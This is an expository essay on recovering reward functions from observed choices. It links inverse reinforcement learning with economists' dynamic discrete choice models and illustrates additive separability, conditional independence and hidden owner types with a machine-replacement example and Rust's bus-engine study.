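# Recovering reward functions from observed choices: additive separability, conditional independence and Gumbel shocks

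## The problem of inferring rewards from recorded choices

Inverse reinforcement learning and dynamic discrete choice are two names for much the same inference. An observer has a record of the situations an agent faced and what it did in each, assumes that it chose well given its own preferences, and infers what those preferences were. The agent might be a commuter picking a route, a doctor picking a treatment, or the superintendent of a bus garage deciding when to replace an engine. Econometricians have built dynamic discrete choice models since the 1980s to measure people's preferences and forecast how they would respond to a new tax or price. Computer scientists took up inverse reinforcement learning around 2000, largely so that machines could learn an objective from demonstrations. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both literatures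 and conclude that they converged on similar mathematics from independent starting points.

### The Markov decision process

Both fields describe the agent's situation as a Markov decision process. In each period the agent is in some state s and picks an action a from a finite set. It then receives a reward r(s,a), which economists call flow utility, and moves to a new state s' with transition probability p(s'|s,a). "Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. The agent multiplies a future reward by a discount factor β, between 0 and 1, for each period of delay. With β = 0.9, a reward of 1 two periods from now counts for 0.81 today.

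A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state. (Economists more often use "policy" for a tax rate or a regulation. Here it always means a decision rule.) The value of following π from state s is the expected discounted sum of rewards:

V_π(s) = E[ r(s₀,a₀) + β r(s₁,a₁) + β² r(s₂,a₂) + … ], starting from s₀ = s.

The agent wants the policy with the highest value. Comparing all possible plans over an endless future is hopeless, and the dynamic programming that Richard Bellman introduced in the 1950s gets round this with a recursion. Write V(s) for the best value attainable from s, and Q(s,a) for the value of taking a now and behaving optimally afterwards. Then

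Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s')

V(s) = maxₐ Q(s,a)

Substituting the first line into the second gives the ordinary Bellman equation. V appears on both sides, but the equation has exactly one solution. Substituting any guess for V into the right-hand side gives a new guess on the left. If two guesses differ by at most d in every state, the new guesses differ by at most βd, so repeating the step brings every starting guess closer to the same solution. (Rawat and Rust state this property for Euclidean distance, where it can fail. It holds when distance is measured by the largest difference across states.) Once the agent has V, the optimal policy is to take the action with the highest Q in each state.

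### A machine that is new or worn

A small example illustrates the whole inference. An owner has a machine that is either new or worn, and each period either keeps it or replaces it. Replacing it always gives a new machine next period. If kept, a new machine has a 50% chance of being worn next period, and a worn machine stays worn. The discount factor is 0.9. The observer has watched many owners and recorded how often they replace new machines and how often they replace worn ones.

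| Recorded state | Action | Chance of new next period | Chance of worn next period | Share of owners choosing it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | Keep | 0.5 | 0.5 | 90% |
| New | Replace | 1 | 0 | 10% |
| Worn | Keep | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| Worn | Replace | 1 | 0 | 50% |

If owners keep choosing this way, about 53% of machines will be new in the long run and 47% will be worn. A record of 1,000 machine-periods would then contain about 526 decisions about new machines, including 53 replacements, and 474 about worn machines, including 237 replacements.

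This example of the Bellman equation uses assumed rewards, not ones inferred from the table. Keeping a new machine costs nothing, keeping a worn one costs 1 per period, and replacing either costs 2. The solution is V(new) = −6.21 and V(worn) = −7.59. An owner who keeps a worn machine for one more period gets −1 + 0.9 × (−7.59) = −7.83, which is worse than the −7.59 from replacing it now. So the optimal owner keeps new machines and replaces worn ones. If replacement cost 3 instead, the optimal owner would never replace a machine. The optimal policy changes at a replacement cost of 29/11, or about 2.64.

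### The problem in reverse

That calculation ran from rewards to behaviour, but the observer has to work from behaviour back to rewards. Rust (1987), in *Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines*, pointed out that operations researchers had a large literature on the best way to maintain deteriorating equipment, and described his own task as the "inverse" of theirs, working from the states and replacement decisions back to the objective. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, notes that the log contains states, actions and next states but never rewards. For the machines, the observer therefore has all the data in the table and none of the costs.

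Economists sometimes recover rewards to explain behaviour. A health economist, for example, may study physicians' treatment decisions to learn how they trade risk against benefit. More often, economists want to predict behaviour in circumstances that have not yet occurred. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily and with little variation, so past data give no direct evidence of what a lower tax would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Gillingham and colleagues estimated Danish consumers' preferences under the old tax and then computed what they would do under other taxes. Gillingham and colleagues found that a lower tax on new cars combined with a higher one on petrol could raise revenue, cut carbon dioxide emissions and leave most citizens better off.

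Engineers can also use a reward inferred from demonstrations as a robot's objective. It is hard to specify in advance what a robot should maximise when it clears a table, but fairly easy to show it someone clearing one. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is in Google Maps, where Barnes and colleagues fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and used it to recommend routes.

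For some of these purposes, one could copy the behaviour without inferring the reward. Machine learning researchers call this imitation learning, and economists' reduced-form models are closely related. Copying has the advantage of not assuming that the agent is optimising. But a copied policy only describes what the agent does in each state under the present transition probabilities. If machines start to wear out twice as fast, the replacement rates in the table don't show what the new rates will be. The owner's costs might well stay the same, though, and the case for inferring rewards rests largely on the hope that rewards don't change when transition probabilities do.

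### Why exact optimality is not enough

In recorded data, agents in the same state often choose differently, which makes it hard to find rewards under which their behaviour solves the Bellman equation. In any given state, one action ordinarily has a higher Q than the others, and an optimal agent always takes it. The choice is open only when actions tie, which requires rewards that balance exactly. In the arithmetic above, this happens only at a replacement cost of 29/11. At any other cost, the model predicts that every owner of a worn machine does the same thing, but in the table half of them replace and half don't. Statistical estimation also fails, because the usual method scores each candidate reward by the probability it gives to the data, and a single owner who departs from the predicted action reduces the probability of the entire record to zero.

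Rust encountered this problem in his data on bus engine replacements. In his first model, accumulated mileage was the only state variable, so the optimal policy was to replace an engine once its mileage passed a fixed threshold. But the actual replacements occurred at mileages from 82,400 to 387,300, a range that no single threshold can produce.

Rust explained the gap between predicted and actual choices by supposing that the superintendent knew things about a bus that the odometer did not show, and acted on them. The superintendent's decision is then a definite function of everything he knows, and it looks random only to someone with less information. Rust rejected the alternative of solving the model first and then adding a random error to cover the gap. He called it internally inconsistent, and he seems clearly right, because it assumes both that the agent optimises and that he randomly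 fails to. Rust's own assumption is a substantive claim about the agent as well as a statistical device. Shares of 10% and 50% don't establish that it is correct, because they could also arise if the owners who keep worn machines have different costs from those who replace them, or if some owners make mistakes.

Even if the behaviour had been perfectly uniform, an observer could infer little about the rewards from knowing that it was optimal. If r(s,a) = 0 for every state and action, every policy earns zero, so every policy is optimal, including the recorded one. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the paper that launched the machine-learning literature, treated as the central difficulty the fact that a large set of rewards makes the observed policy optimal, which they called degeneracy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) trace the observation back to Russell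 in 1998 and note that it holds even for an observer with perfect information about optimal behaviour, so a longer record wouldn't help.

Ruling out the zero reward by hand does not solve the problem, because many other rewards are consistent with the same choices. Suppose all owners keep new machines and replace worn ones, and the observer knows that keeping a new machine costs nothing and keeping a worn one costs 1. Any replacement cost from 0 up to 2.64 makes this behaviour optimal. An optimal choice shows that one Q is at least as large as another, but not how much larger. Rust made a related point about his threshold model, in which the threshold mileage contains all the information about replacement. From that single number, he could recover at most one cost parameter.

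In the actual machine data the two difficulties combine in a rather striking way. Some owners keep and some replace in both states. If all of them have the same rewards and all are exactly optimal, then keeping and replacing must tie for new machines and must tie again for worn ones. But if the actions tie everywhere, nothing an owner does makes any difference to the total, so every policy is optimal. Setting Q(s,a) equal to V(s) for both actions and rearranging gives the rewards that have this property:

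r(s,a) = V(s) − β Σₛ' p(s'|s,a) V(s'), for any function V whatever.

The zero reward is the simplest case. Under all of these rewards, the observed shares of 10% and 50% are optimal, but shares of 90% and 5% would have been optimal too. The frequencies in the table therefore don't help identify the reward, even though they look like the most informative data in it.

Ng and Russell responded by choosing, among the rewards that make the observed policy optimal, the one that separates that policy most sharply from the others. This turns the search into a linear program, which a computer can solve efficiently. They offered the rule as a heuristic, and it is best read as one, because nothing in the agent's behaviour shows that its rewards separate good policies from bad ones as sharply as possible.

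### Random utility and the two lineages

Both fields eventually dealt with this problem by building the randomness into the agent's problem. Economists did so first, in work on urban transport. Around 1970 planners forecast travel with gravity models, which treat the flow of trips between two zones as proportional to their sizes and inversely proportional to the travel time between them. Daniel McFadden, in a recollection for Access Magazine, calls these models too coarse to predict how travellers choose between car, bus and train. He proposed to model the individual traveller instead. People differ in their tastes, so as the train gets cheaper they switch to it at different prices. Each traveller acts in their own interest, and together their choices give the probability that a traveller takes the train at a given price.

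This is the random utility idea, for which McFadden drew on Thurstone, Marschak and Luce. The payoff from option a has a part v(a) that the observer can model and a part ε(a) that the observer cannot see. The person takes the option with the highest total, and so

probability of choosing a = Pr[ v(a) + ε(a) ≥ v(b) + ε(b) for every other option b ].

A small change in v(a) now produces a small change in how often people choose a, so choice frequencies provide information about the size of differences in v. McFadden (1972), in *Conditional Logit Analysis of Qualitative Choice Behavior*, developed the version with a convenient formula, the multinomial logit, known in machine learning as the softmax rule. He then used the approach to forecast ridership on the San Francisco area's BART railway before it opened. The official forecast was that BART would carry about 15% of work trips. McFadden's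 team forecast 6.3%, and the figure in 1975 was 6.2%. By his own account, they were partly right for the wrong reasons, since they had overestimated both how far people would walk to a station and how much they would use buses. A model can predict the total accurately even when its estimated preferences are wrong, so a good fit alone does not show that a recovered reward is correct.

McFadden's travellers make a one-off choice. Rust extended the model to choices that affect what the agent faces later. He added the discounted expected value of what follows to the immediate payoff of each action. McFadden's model is the special case in which the action has no effect on the next state.

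Machine-learning researchers took longer to include randomness in their models of choice. Ng and Russell wanted to find out what reward a natural system is optimising and to let a machine learn skilled behaviour from an expert. Researchers at first refined their idea of separating the expert's policy from other policies by a margin. According to Rawat and Rust, Ziebart and colleagues objected that real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes suboptimal, and that the modelled features leave out things the expert cared about. Their maximum-entropy method, published in 2008 and revised for uncertain transitions in 2010, selects the most random policy that matches the expert's average behaviour on chosen features, which again gives the softmax rule.

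Kang proves that, with matching conventions for the size and mean of the shocks, the economists' model and the maximum-entropy model give the same policy for the same reward, so an observer could not distinguish them from any record of states and actions. But the models make different assumptions about the agent. The economists assume that a person makes a definite choice in light of something the observer can't see. In the maximum-entropy model, the agent values randomness for its own sake, and Rawat and Rust say it is not clear why a person would. The economists' interpretation is therefore more natural for human choices.

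Either version rules out the zero reward. Suppose each action's payoff includes a shock, drawn anew every period from the same distribution for keeping and replacing. An owner whose rewards are all zero takes the action with the larger shock, so half of all owners replace the machine, whatever its state. This matches the observed rate for worn machines but not for new ones, which only 10% of owners replace. Many other rewards still fit both rates, and which ones do depends on what the observer assumes about the shocks.

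## Adding a shock to each action's reward: additive separability

To build the unseen shocks into the model, economists split the agent's situation in two. The agent sees (s, ε), where s is the recorded state and ε is a list of numbers, one for each action. The observer sees only s. Additive separability is the assumption that taking action a pays

r(s,a) + ε(a),

where each shock ε(a) averages zero. An owner with a worn machine therefore gets r(worn, keep) + ε(keep) from keeping it this period, and r(worn, replace) + ε(replace) from replacing it. However many things the observer fails to record, they affect the payoffs only through these two numbers.

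For Rust's bus engines, the shocks include several factors that the mileage record doesn't show. *Nested Fixed Point*, a chapter of an online textbook, lists the condition of each component, the drivers' reports on how well a bus is running, and the number of open service bays. An open bay raises ε(replace), and a bad report from a driver lowers ε(keep).

### How a definite choice looks random

The owner compares two sums, and keeps the machine if

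Q(s,keep) + ε(keep) ≥ Q(s,replace) + ε(replace).

(Leaving ε out of Q requires a further assumption, conditional independence, which the next section covers.) Write d(s) for the advantage of keeping, Q(s,keep) − Q(s,replace). The owner keeps whenever the shocks favour replacement by no more than d(s). Suppose the advantage is 2.2 for a new machine. An owner whose shocks favour replacement by 1 keeps it, and an owner whose shocks favour replacement by 3 replaces it. Neither of them is randomising, but the observer sees two identical records followed by different choices, and can only give a probability:

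π(keep|s) = F(d(s)),

where F(x) is the chance that the shocks favour replacement by x or less.

This greatly simplifies the problem. Although the owner's problem has an infinite horizon, each decision has the same form as one of McFadden's one-off travel choices, with Q in place of the immediate payoff. The observer only needs to know how the total effect of the bays, the drivers and the components varies, not how they combine to produce it.

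Aguirregabiria and Mira (2007), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice Structural Models*, also require that each shock can take any value on the real line, so that every action has some chance of being the best one in every state. If each shock had to lie between −1 and 1, the shocks could favour replacement by at most 2, and an owner for whom keeping a new machine had an advantage of 2.2 would never replace it. If the data included even one such replacement, it would have zero probability under the model, which is the problem the shocks were meant to remove.

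### Why the reward is an average payoff

Suppose a replacement costs 2 to buy and causes unrecorded disruption that costs another 0.5 on average. An analyst could set r(s,replace) = −2 and give the shock a mean of −0.5, or set r(s,replace) = −2.5 and give it a mean of zero. Both versions give the same sum of reward and shock in every period, and therefore the same choices, so choice data can't be used to distinguish them. Setting the mean to zero is a convention, but it makes r the average payoff of an action in a recorded state, including the average effect of everything unrecorded. The −2.5 therefore includes the average disruption as well as the purchase price. An analyst who uses it for a firm with a spare machine, where replacement disrupts nothing, will predict too few replacements.

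Additive separability on its own rules nothing out. Tang (2009), in *Rationalizable Counterfactual Choice Probabilities in Dynamic Binary Choice Processes*, calls it "merely a reparametrization". Any payoff that depends on s, a and some unrecorded facts can be written as r(s,a) + ε(a), where r(s,a) is the average payoff from action a in state s and ε(a) is the remainder, which therefore averages zero.

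The further assumption that the shocks have the same distribution in every recorded state does rule things out. Tang notes that many empirical studies make this assumption. When economists say that additivity is restrictive, they usually mean both assumptions together, and from here on "additivity" refers to both.

### Payoffs that break it

Under additivity, the unrecorded facts have to matter as much in one recorded state as in another. Money is an obvious case where they may not. Suppose an owner's payoff is the logarithm of the cash he has left, that the data record his cash at the start of the period, and that a replacement costs 2. For an owner with 4, replacing costs ln(4/2) = 0.69 in payoff. An unrecorded bill of 1 raises this to ln(3/1) = 1.10, which is a large shift towards keeping. For an owner with 40, the same bill raises the cost of replacing from 0.051 to 0.053. No single distribution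 of shocks can describe the effect of unexpected bills on both owners. (If payoffs were linear in cash, the bill would reduce the payoff of both actions equally and drop out of the comparison.)

Aguirregabiria and Mira discuss the problem using a model of retirement. Each year a person either works or retires, and the payoff depends on consumption, weighted by recorded health, marital status and age. The additive shocks represent passing changes in how much the person values leisure. Two people with the same record may value extra consumption differently, but this cannot explain their different retirement dates in the model. The model also omits uncertainty, from unrecorded causes, about how much people will value consumption in later years, which someone considering early retirement would presumably worry about. Aguirregabiria and Mira warn that omitting this uncertainty may distort the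 estimate of risk aversion, which is often the main quantity of interest in a pension study.

Their other example is Keane and Wolpin's model of young men's careers, in which the wage is an exponential function of schooling, experience and a shock. A good shock raises the wage by a given percentage, so the same good shock is worth more to a man with more schooling. Men also see the shock before they choose an occupation, so the observed wages come disproportionately from men whose shocks were good. An ordinary regression on those wages gives biased estimates of the effect of schooling on wages.

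### The machine owner with a varying workload

Suppose the cost of running a worn machine depends on how much work comes in, while a new machine copes with any load. Let w be 0 for a new machine and 1 for a worn one. Keeping pays

k − θw + ε(keep),

where k is what a new machine earns, and θ is a cost of wear that changes from period to period. In busy periods θ is 2 above its average and in slack periods it is 2 below. The two are equally likely, and one period's workload doesn't affect the next. The owner knows whether the period is busy, but the observer does not. The remaining shocks are Gumbel with scale 1, so F(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

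If the advantage of keeping a worn machine averages zero, it is 2 in slack periods, when 88% of owners keep the machine, and −2 in busy periods, when 12% do. Overall, 50% keep it, as in the recorded data. Workload makes no difference for new machines, and an advantage of 2.20 gives the recorded 90%. This model fits the data perfectly, but so does an additive model that leaves out workload, so the analyst can't tell from the fit which model is right. Tang proves that for any choice probabilities between two actions, some rewards will fit them, even when the analyst knows the shock distribution.

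Now suppose the analyst assumes additivity, and knows what a replacement costs and that it costs the same in both states. The analyst's first error is to underestimate the cost of wear. The owner of a worn machine can run it through the slack periods and replace it when work picks up. With this flexibility, having a worn machine and choosing well is worth 1.13 more, on average, than replacing it at once. In the additive model the figure is only ln 2, or 0.69, so the analyst undervalues a worn machine by 0.43. An owner who keeps a worn machine will still have it next period, so the analyst undervalues the future that follows from keeping it by 0.9 × 0.43 = 0.39. To explain why half of the owners keep their worn machines anyway, the analyst has to infer that a worn machine costs 0.39 less per period to run than it really does. If a replacement costs 2, the analyst infers a running cost of 0.55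 when the true average is 0.94.

Some of the analyst's predictions are also wrong. Suppose the manufacturer offers a rebate of 1 on replacements for this period only, and nobody expects another. The analyst predicts that the replacement rate for worn machines will rise from 50% to 73%, but it rises only to 61%, because in most cases the workload already determines the choice. For new machines, the analyst correctly predicts a rise from 10% to 23%.

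By Tang's argument, the analyst could have moved the workload term into ε(keep) and called the result additive. The shock would then vary more for worn machines than for new ones. The analyst made both mistakes by assuming the same spread in both states, and would have avoided them by knowing how much the spread differed.

An analyst who uses maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning makes the same mistake without mentioning shocks. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL and Dynamic Discrete Choice Model*, point out that this method infers the same rewards as the economists' model. It assumes that the agent values randomness equally in every state, which amounts to assuming that the shocks have the same spread in every state.

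### What an observer can learn with weaker assumptions

Suppose the analyst still assumes that the shocks have the same distribution in every state, but does not know its shape. Since 90% of owners keep new machines and 50% keep worn ones, the advantage of keeping must be greater for new machines. If the shocks are also as likely to favour keeping as replacing, the advantage is zero for worn machines. The advantage for new machines depends on the shape of the distribution. It is 2.20 with Gumbel shocks. If the difference between the two shocks has the same variance as in the Gumbel case but is normal, the advantage is 2.32, and if it is uniform, 2.51. Additivity does not require the Gumbel distribution. *Some remarks on CCP-based estimators of dynamic models* describes how to calculate action values from choice probabilities, by linear or convex programming, for any parametric distribution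 of the shocks.

Tang shows how to make predictions without choosing a distribution for the shock. In each recorded state, the distribution affects behaviour only through two numbers: the shock at which the agent switches actions, and a measure of the agent's average gain from being able to switch. The conditions for optimal choice are linear in these numbers and in the rewards. Assuming that all states share the same distribution gives a set of inequalities (for example, a state in which more owners keep must have a higher switching point). A computer can then check whether some rewards and some distribution would produce both a proposed prediction and the recorded choices. The predictions that pass this check form the bounds.

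In one of Tang's examples there are three states, with observed choice probabilities of 1/3, 3/5 and 1/2, and the analyst wants to predict choices after the transition probabilities change. With Gumbel shocks, the product of the three odds must stay at 0.75, whatever the rewards are. Knowing which action has the higher reward in each state, and how some of the reward differences rank, narrows the prediction further. If the shock distribution is unknown, the set of possible predictions is larger, though Tang finds that it can still be quite small compared with the set of all possible outcomes. The method requires a choice between only two actions, finitely many states, shocks that are independent of the state and whose difference has a median of zero, and usually some prior knowledge of how the rewards rank. It also gives a range of predictions instead of a reward.

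Blevins (2014), in *Nonparametric identification of dynamic decision processes with discrete and continuous choices*, relaxes additivity by using a second, continuous choice that the analyst observes. For example, a firm first decides whether to run a plant, with the usual additive shocks, then learns its costs for the period and decides how much to produce. The cost shock may interact with the state and output in any way, provided that a more favourable shock always leads to more output. Therefore, among running plants in the same recorded state, the one at the 70th percentile of output is also at the 70th percentile of the cost shock. The analyst can infer the shock's value from output if its distribution is known or can be identified from further restrictions. The analyst must also know the discount factor and the payoffs for one discrete action and at one level of output. Without another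 restriction, the method recovers payoffs only at the output levels that firms choose.

Blevins has a separate result for additive shocks that applies to the machine owner. When there are two actions, the analyst can recover the distribution of the difference between their shocks from variables that each affect the payoff of only one action. For replacement, such a variable could be a dealer's discount that is set afresh each month. As the discount varies, so does the advantage of keeping, and the share of owners who replace at each discount traces out F. A discount that lasted would also change what owners expect later, so the analyst could no longer tell how far the advantage had moved. Blevins requires such a variable for each action, and it must vary continuously and be independent of the shocks. The result also requires the difference between the shocks to have a median of zero and,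 as already mentioned, the discount factor and payoffs to be known. The analyst can recover F only over the range that the variables cover.

These conditions are demanding, but they let the shock distribution differ between new and worn machines. An analyst with such data could trace the two curves separately and would find the same flatter response among owners of worn machines that the single rebate produced above. Rust, and later Magnac and Thesmar, had shown that choices alone don't identify the shock distribution. Blevins explains that this result doesn't contradict theirs, because they considered only discrete states, and Rust let the shocks depend on every recorded variable.

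### Judging the assumption in practice

Most datasets contain no such discount, so analysts usually have to judge additivity from what they know about the decision. In practice, this means listing what the agent probably knew that the data leave out, and asking whether each item would matter equally in every recorded state. The answers for the machines and buses might look like this.

| Unrecorded factor | Payoff it changes | Does its effect vary with the recorded state? |
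|---|---|---|
| Open service bay | Replacing | Probably not, since a free bay saves the same trouble at any mileage |
| Workload this period | Keeping | Yes, if worn machines cope badly with heavy work |
| Unexpected bill | Both, but replacing more if owners are risk averse | Yes, if owners are risk averse and the data record their wealth |
| Component condition | Keeping | Probably, since old engines differ more from one another than new ones |

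An interaction matters more when the factor varies more relative to the rest of the shock. If θ had varied by ±1 instead of ±2, the error in the running cost would have been 0.11 rather than 0.39.

The best remedy is to record the factor and include it in s, where it can interact with anything. Aguirregabiria and Mira say the assumption "may not be too restrictive" when the data include many variables that vary between people and over time and are correlated with their choices. That seems right, as long as those variables include the ones that interact. If the workload is missing, other variables help only if they predict it. If the factor can't be recorded, an analyst can let the cost of wear vary at random and average the choice probabilities over its possible values, but this requires assuming a distribution for it. That would work for the workload, which changes afresh each period, but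 not for component condition, which carries over from one month to the next and so also violates conditional independence.

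## Making shocks independent over time: conditional independence

A cracked casing that makes a machine expensive to run this month will still be cracked next month, and an owner who knows about it will plan accordingly. Conditional independence is the assumption that the agent's unrecorded information contains nothing that lasts in this way. Rust stated it as a factorisation:

p(s', ε'|s, ε, a) = g(ε'|s') p(s'|s,a).

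The left-hand side is the joint probability of next period's recorded state and next period's shocks, given everything the agent knows now and the action taken. The current shocks ε appear in neither term on the right, and each absence is a separate assumption. Because g doesn't contain ε, this period's shocks give no further information about next period's shocks to someone who knows s'. Because p doesn't contain ε, the current shocks affect the next state only by changing which action the agent takes.

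Rust lets the shock distribution g vary with the recorded state. Under additivity in the previous section's sense, g is the same in every state, and the agent draws new shocks each period.

Rust's own examples of shocks cast some doubt on both claims. He suggests that a very low ε(replace) could mean that the garage has no rebuilt engines in stock, and a shortage might well continue into the next month. A very low ε(keep) could be a component failure that sends the bus into the shop. The bus would then cover fewer miles, so the failure would affect next month's mileage even if the superintendent kept the engine. Rust admitted that the assumption was strong. Rawat and Rust call it restrictive and attribute it to computational considerations, which are easiest to see in the agent's Bellman equation.

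### From a dynamic problem to a static choice

Let V(s,ε) be the best value attainable by an agent who is in state s and has already seen the shocks. Then

V(s,ε) = maxₐ { r(s,a) + ε(a) + β E[ V(s',ε') | s, ε, a ] }.

In general, the expectation at the end depends on ε, since today's shocks may help the agent forecast tomorrow's. Under conditional independence, the agent averages over next period's shocks using g and over next period's states using p, and neither involves ε. Averaging V(s',ε') over the shocks leaves a number that depends only on s', which is the state value V(s'). The equation becomes

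V(s,ε) = maxₐ [ Q(s,a) + ε(a) ].

Q has the same formula as in the ordinary Bellman equation, but V(s') is now this average over the shocks. The future adds one fixed number to the value of each action, which is why we could leave ε out of Q in the previous section and treat each decision as a one-off choice.

A persistent shock violates conditional independence. Suppose an owner has an even chance of replacing a worn machine, with Gumbel shocks of scale 1, and an unusual fault adds 1 to the cost of keeping it. If the fault disappears by next period, the chance of replacement rises to 73%. If it lasts until the owner replaces the machine, it also makes keeping the machine worse in every later period, so the advantage of keeping falls by 1.43 instead of 1 and the chance of replacement rises to 81%. An analyst who assumes that every shock is temporary will wrongly infer from the larger response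 that the fault cost 1.43.

Conditional independence also greatly reduces computation. Rust divided mileage into 90 intervals, so he had to solve for 90 numbers. If the value also depended on the two shocks, even a crude grid of 20 values for each would raise this to 36,000. He would then have had to average over the shocks again to obtain the choice probabilities.

### What it implies for the record

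The probability of an agent's whole history now splits into simple factors. Given the initial state and action, the rest of the record has probability

Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) × Πₜ p(sₜ|sₜ₋₁,aₜ₋₁).

Only the product on the left involves the rewards. Suppose an owner starts with a new machine and keeps it, finds it worn and keeps it again, and then replaces it. With the shares from the original table, the choices contribute 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.225 and the transitions contribute 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the probability of this history is 0.1125. If the shocks were dependent over time, the analyst couldn't multiply the three choice probabilities, because the decision to keep the worn machine would be evidence about the shocks behind the next decision.

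Rust used the split to estimate the model in stages. He first estimated how mileage grows, which doesn't require solving the Bellman equation, and then estimated the costs from the replacement decisions. When he later estimated everything together, the results were nearly the same.

The factorisation has a further consequence that an analyst can check. The current action depends only on the current state and the current shocks, and the current shocks are unrelated to anything earlier, except through the current state. Therefore

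Pr(aₜ | sₜ, sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₂, …) = π(aₜ|sₜ).

Past actions can still matter by changing the state. If an engine was replaced last month, the new one has almost no mileage, so the superintendent is unlikely to replace it again. Rust identifies this with what James Heckman called structural state dependence. But among buses with the same mileage, earlier decisions should not help predict this month's decision. The maximum-entropy model has the same implication, because its agent randomises afresh each period using probabilities that depend only on the recorded state.

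### Two types of owner

Suppose the record covers two equally common types of owner. Both replace 10% of new machines each period, but quick replacers replace 80% of their worn machines and slow replacers only 20%. Each owner satisfies conditional independence, but the observer can't tell the types apart.

In the long run, a quick replacer has a worn machine 36% of the time and a slow replacer 69% of the time. Slow replacers therefore own about two-thirds of the worn machines, which puts the pooled replacement rate for worn machines at 40.5%, below the 50% that a simple average of the two types would give. Among machines that were also worn in the previous period and that their owners kept, the replacement rate is only 26.9%, because most quick replacers have already dropped out of this group. If all owners had the same payoffs and conditional independence held, the rate would be 40.5% in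 this group too.

The pattern is clearer when the analyst separates machines by how long they have been worn:

| Period in the worn state | Share belonging to quick replacers | Replacement rate |
|---|---|---|
| First | 67.5% | 60.5% |
| Second | 34.2% | 40.5% |
| Third | 11.5% | 26.9% |
| Fourth | 3.1% | 21.9% |

The second and third rates match the two averages above only because 80% and 20% add up to 100%. The mix of owners changes from one row to the next, but each owner's behaviour stays the same. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, call this change in the mix dynamic selection.

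An analyst could misread this record in two ways. The simpler mistake is to ignore the history and fit one payoff to the pooled rates of 10% and 40.5%. With Gumbel shocks of scale 1 and a known replacement cost of 2, this payoff fits both rates perfectly and implies that a worn machine costs 0.36 per period to run. The true cost is 1.51 for quick replacers and almost zero for slow ones, so the average across owners is 0.75, about twice the estimate.

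A more careful analyst notices that the replacement rate falls and adds "worn last period too" to the recorded state, but still assumes one common payoff. The inferred running cost is then 1.54 in a machine's first worn period and 0.11 after that. These estimates wrongly suggest that owners get used to worn machines, or that wear stops being a problem once a machine has survived a period of it. They also lead to bad predictions. Suppose an unexpected shortage of parts prevents all replacements for one period. Machines that had just become worn will be in their second worn period when parts return, and the analyst predicts that owners will replace 26.9% of them. In fact owners will replace 60.5%, because the shortage made everyone wait, including the owners who tend to replace quickly.

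### Testing for dependence on history

The basic test compares agents in the same recorded state who have different histories. In a record of 1,000 machine-periods from these owners, about 213 would be a machine's first worn period and 313 a later one. The replacement rates of 60.5% and 26.9% differ by nearly eight standard errors, so the analyst would be unlikely to miss the difference. With more recorded variables, analysts usually add last period's action to a model of the current choice and check whether it improves the prediction.

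Rejecting conditional independence doesn't show why it fails, since hidden types, persistent shocks, real habits and a missing feature of the machine can all make history matter. The record of choices can sometimes be used to tell these explanations apart. An effect that comes from the machine, such as from a cracked casing, should vanish when the owner buys another one, while an effect that comes from the owner should persist. In the example with two types of owner, those who replaced their previous worn machine at the first opportunity do the same with the next one 74% of the time, compared with 41% for those who kept the previous one for at least one more period, a difference that a cracked casing can't explain.

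The test also detects only memory, so it misses shocks that have no memory but affect the next state directly. For example, an owner who knows that a heavy job will wear the machine out may replace it before the job arrives. The machines that owners keep will then wear out less often than machines kept at random, and the analyst will underestimate the risk of keeping one. The test will not detect this, because past actions will still not help predict current ones. The analyst could discover the problem only through knowledge of the setting or a record of upcoming jobs.

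Rust's mileage data raise a related problem. His model implies that a bus's mileage this month is unrelated to its mileage last month. But when he regressed monthly mileage on the previous two months' mileage, after subtracting each bus's average, the coefficient on last month's mileage was 0.42, fifteen times its standard error. After he grouped the mileage into 5,000-mile intervals, the effect was no longer significant at the 1% level, and he used the grouped data. He acknowledged that grouping had probably discarded information. Grouping also couldn't change what the superintendent knew about which buses were being driven more than usual.

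Independence between agents is a separate assumption, which Rust needed to multiply the probabilities of different buses' histories. A referee pointed out that a shortage of service bays would delay several replacements at once. Rust agreed but thought this mattered less than his assumption of conditional independence.

### Recording the difference, or inferring hidden types

As with factors that break additivity, the best fix is to record whatever persists. Rust knew the model of every bus, so he could estimate costs separately for the newer buses and those from 1975. In units of the shock scale, the estimated replacement costs were 11.7 and 10.1. Pooling the buses gave 9.8, lower than either. A likelihood ratio test on the full model overwhelmingly rejected common parameters, with a statistic of 85, but most of this came from differences in mileage. His log-likelihoods for the replacement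 decisions alone give a statistic of about 8.6. If the costs were the same, a value at least this large would occur by chance a little over 1% of the time. Without the split between choices and transitions, it would have been hard to separate differences in costs from differences in mileage.

When the data don't record the difference, most repairs keep conditional independence but add a hidden variable to the state. They assume that the shocks are independent over time given both s and this variable, then try to infer the variable's role from the pattern of choices over time.

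A finite mixture is the simplest version. The analyst assumes that there are a few permanent types, calculates the probability of an owner's history under each type, and averages these probabilities using the types' shares. The machine record shows why this can work. Let q₁ and q₂ be the two types' chances of keeping a worn machine, and w the first type's share of the owners whose machines have just become worn. The shares of machines that owners keep through one, two and three worn periods are

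w q₁ + (1 − w) q₂ = 39.5%

w q₁² + (1 − w) q₂² = 23.5%

w q₁³ + (1 − w) q₂³ = 17.2%.

These are three equations in three unknowns. The solution is q₁ = 0.2, q₂ = 0.8 and w = 0.675, which is unique except for the order in which the types are labeled. The analyst can then infer a separate reward for each type. A single period would give only the first equation, which infinitely many combinations satisfy. Three types would require five periods.

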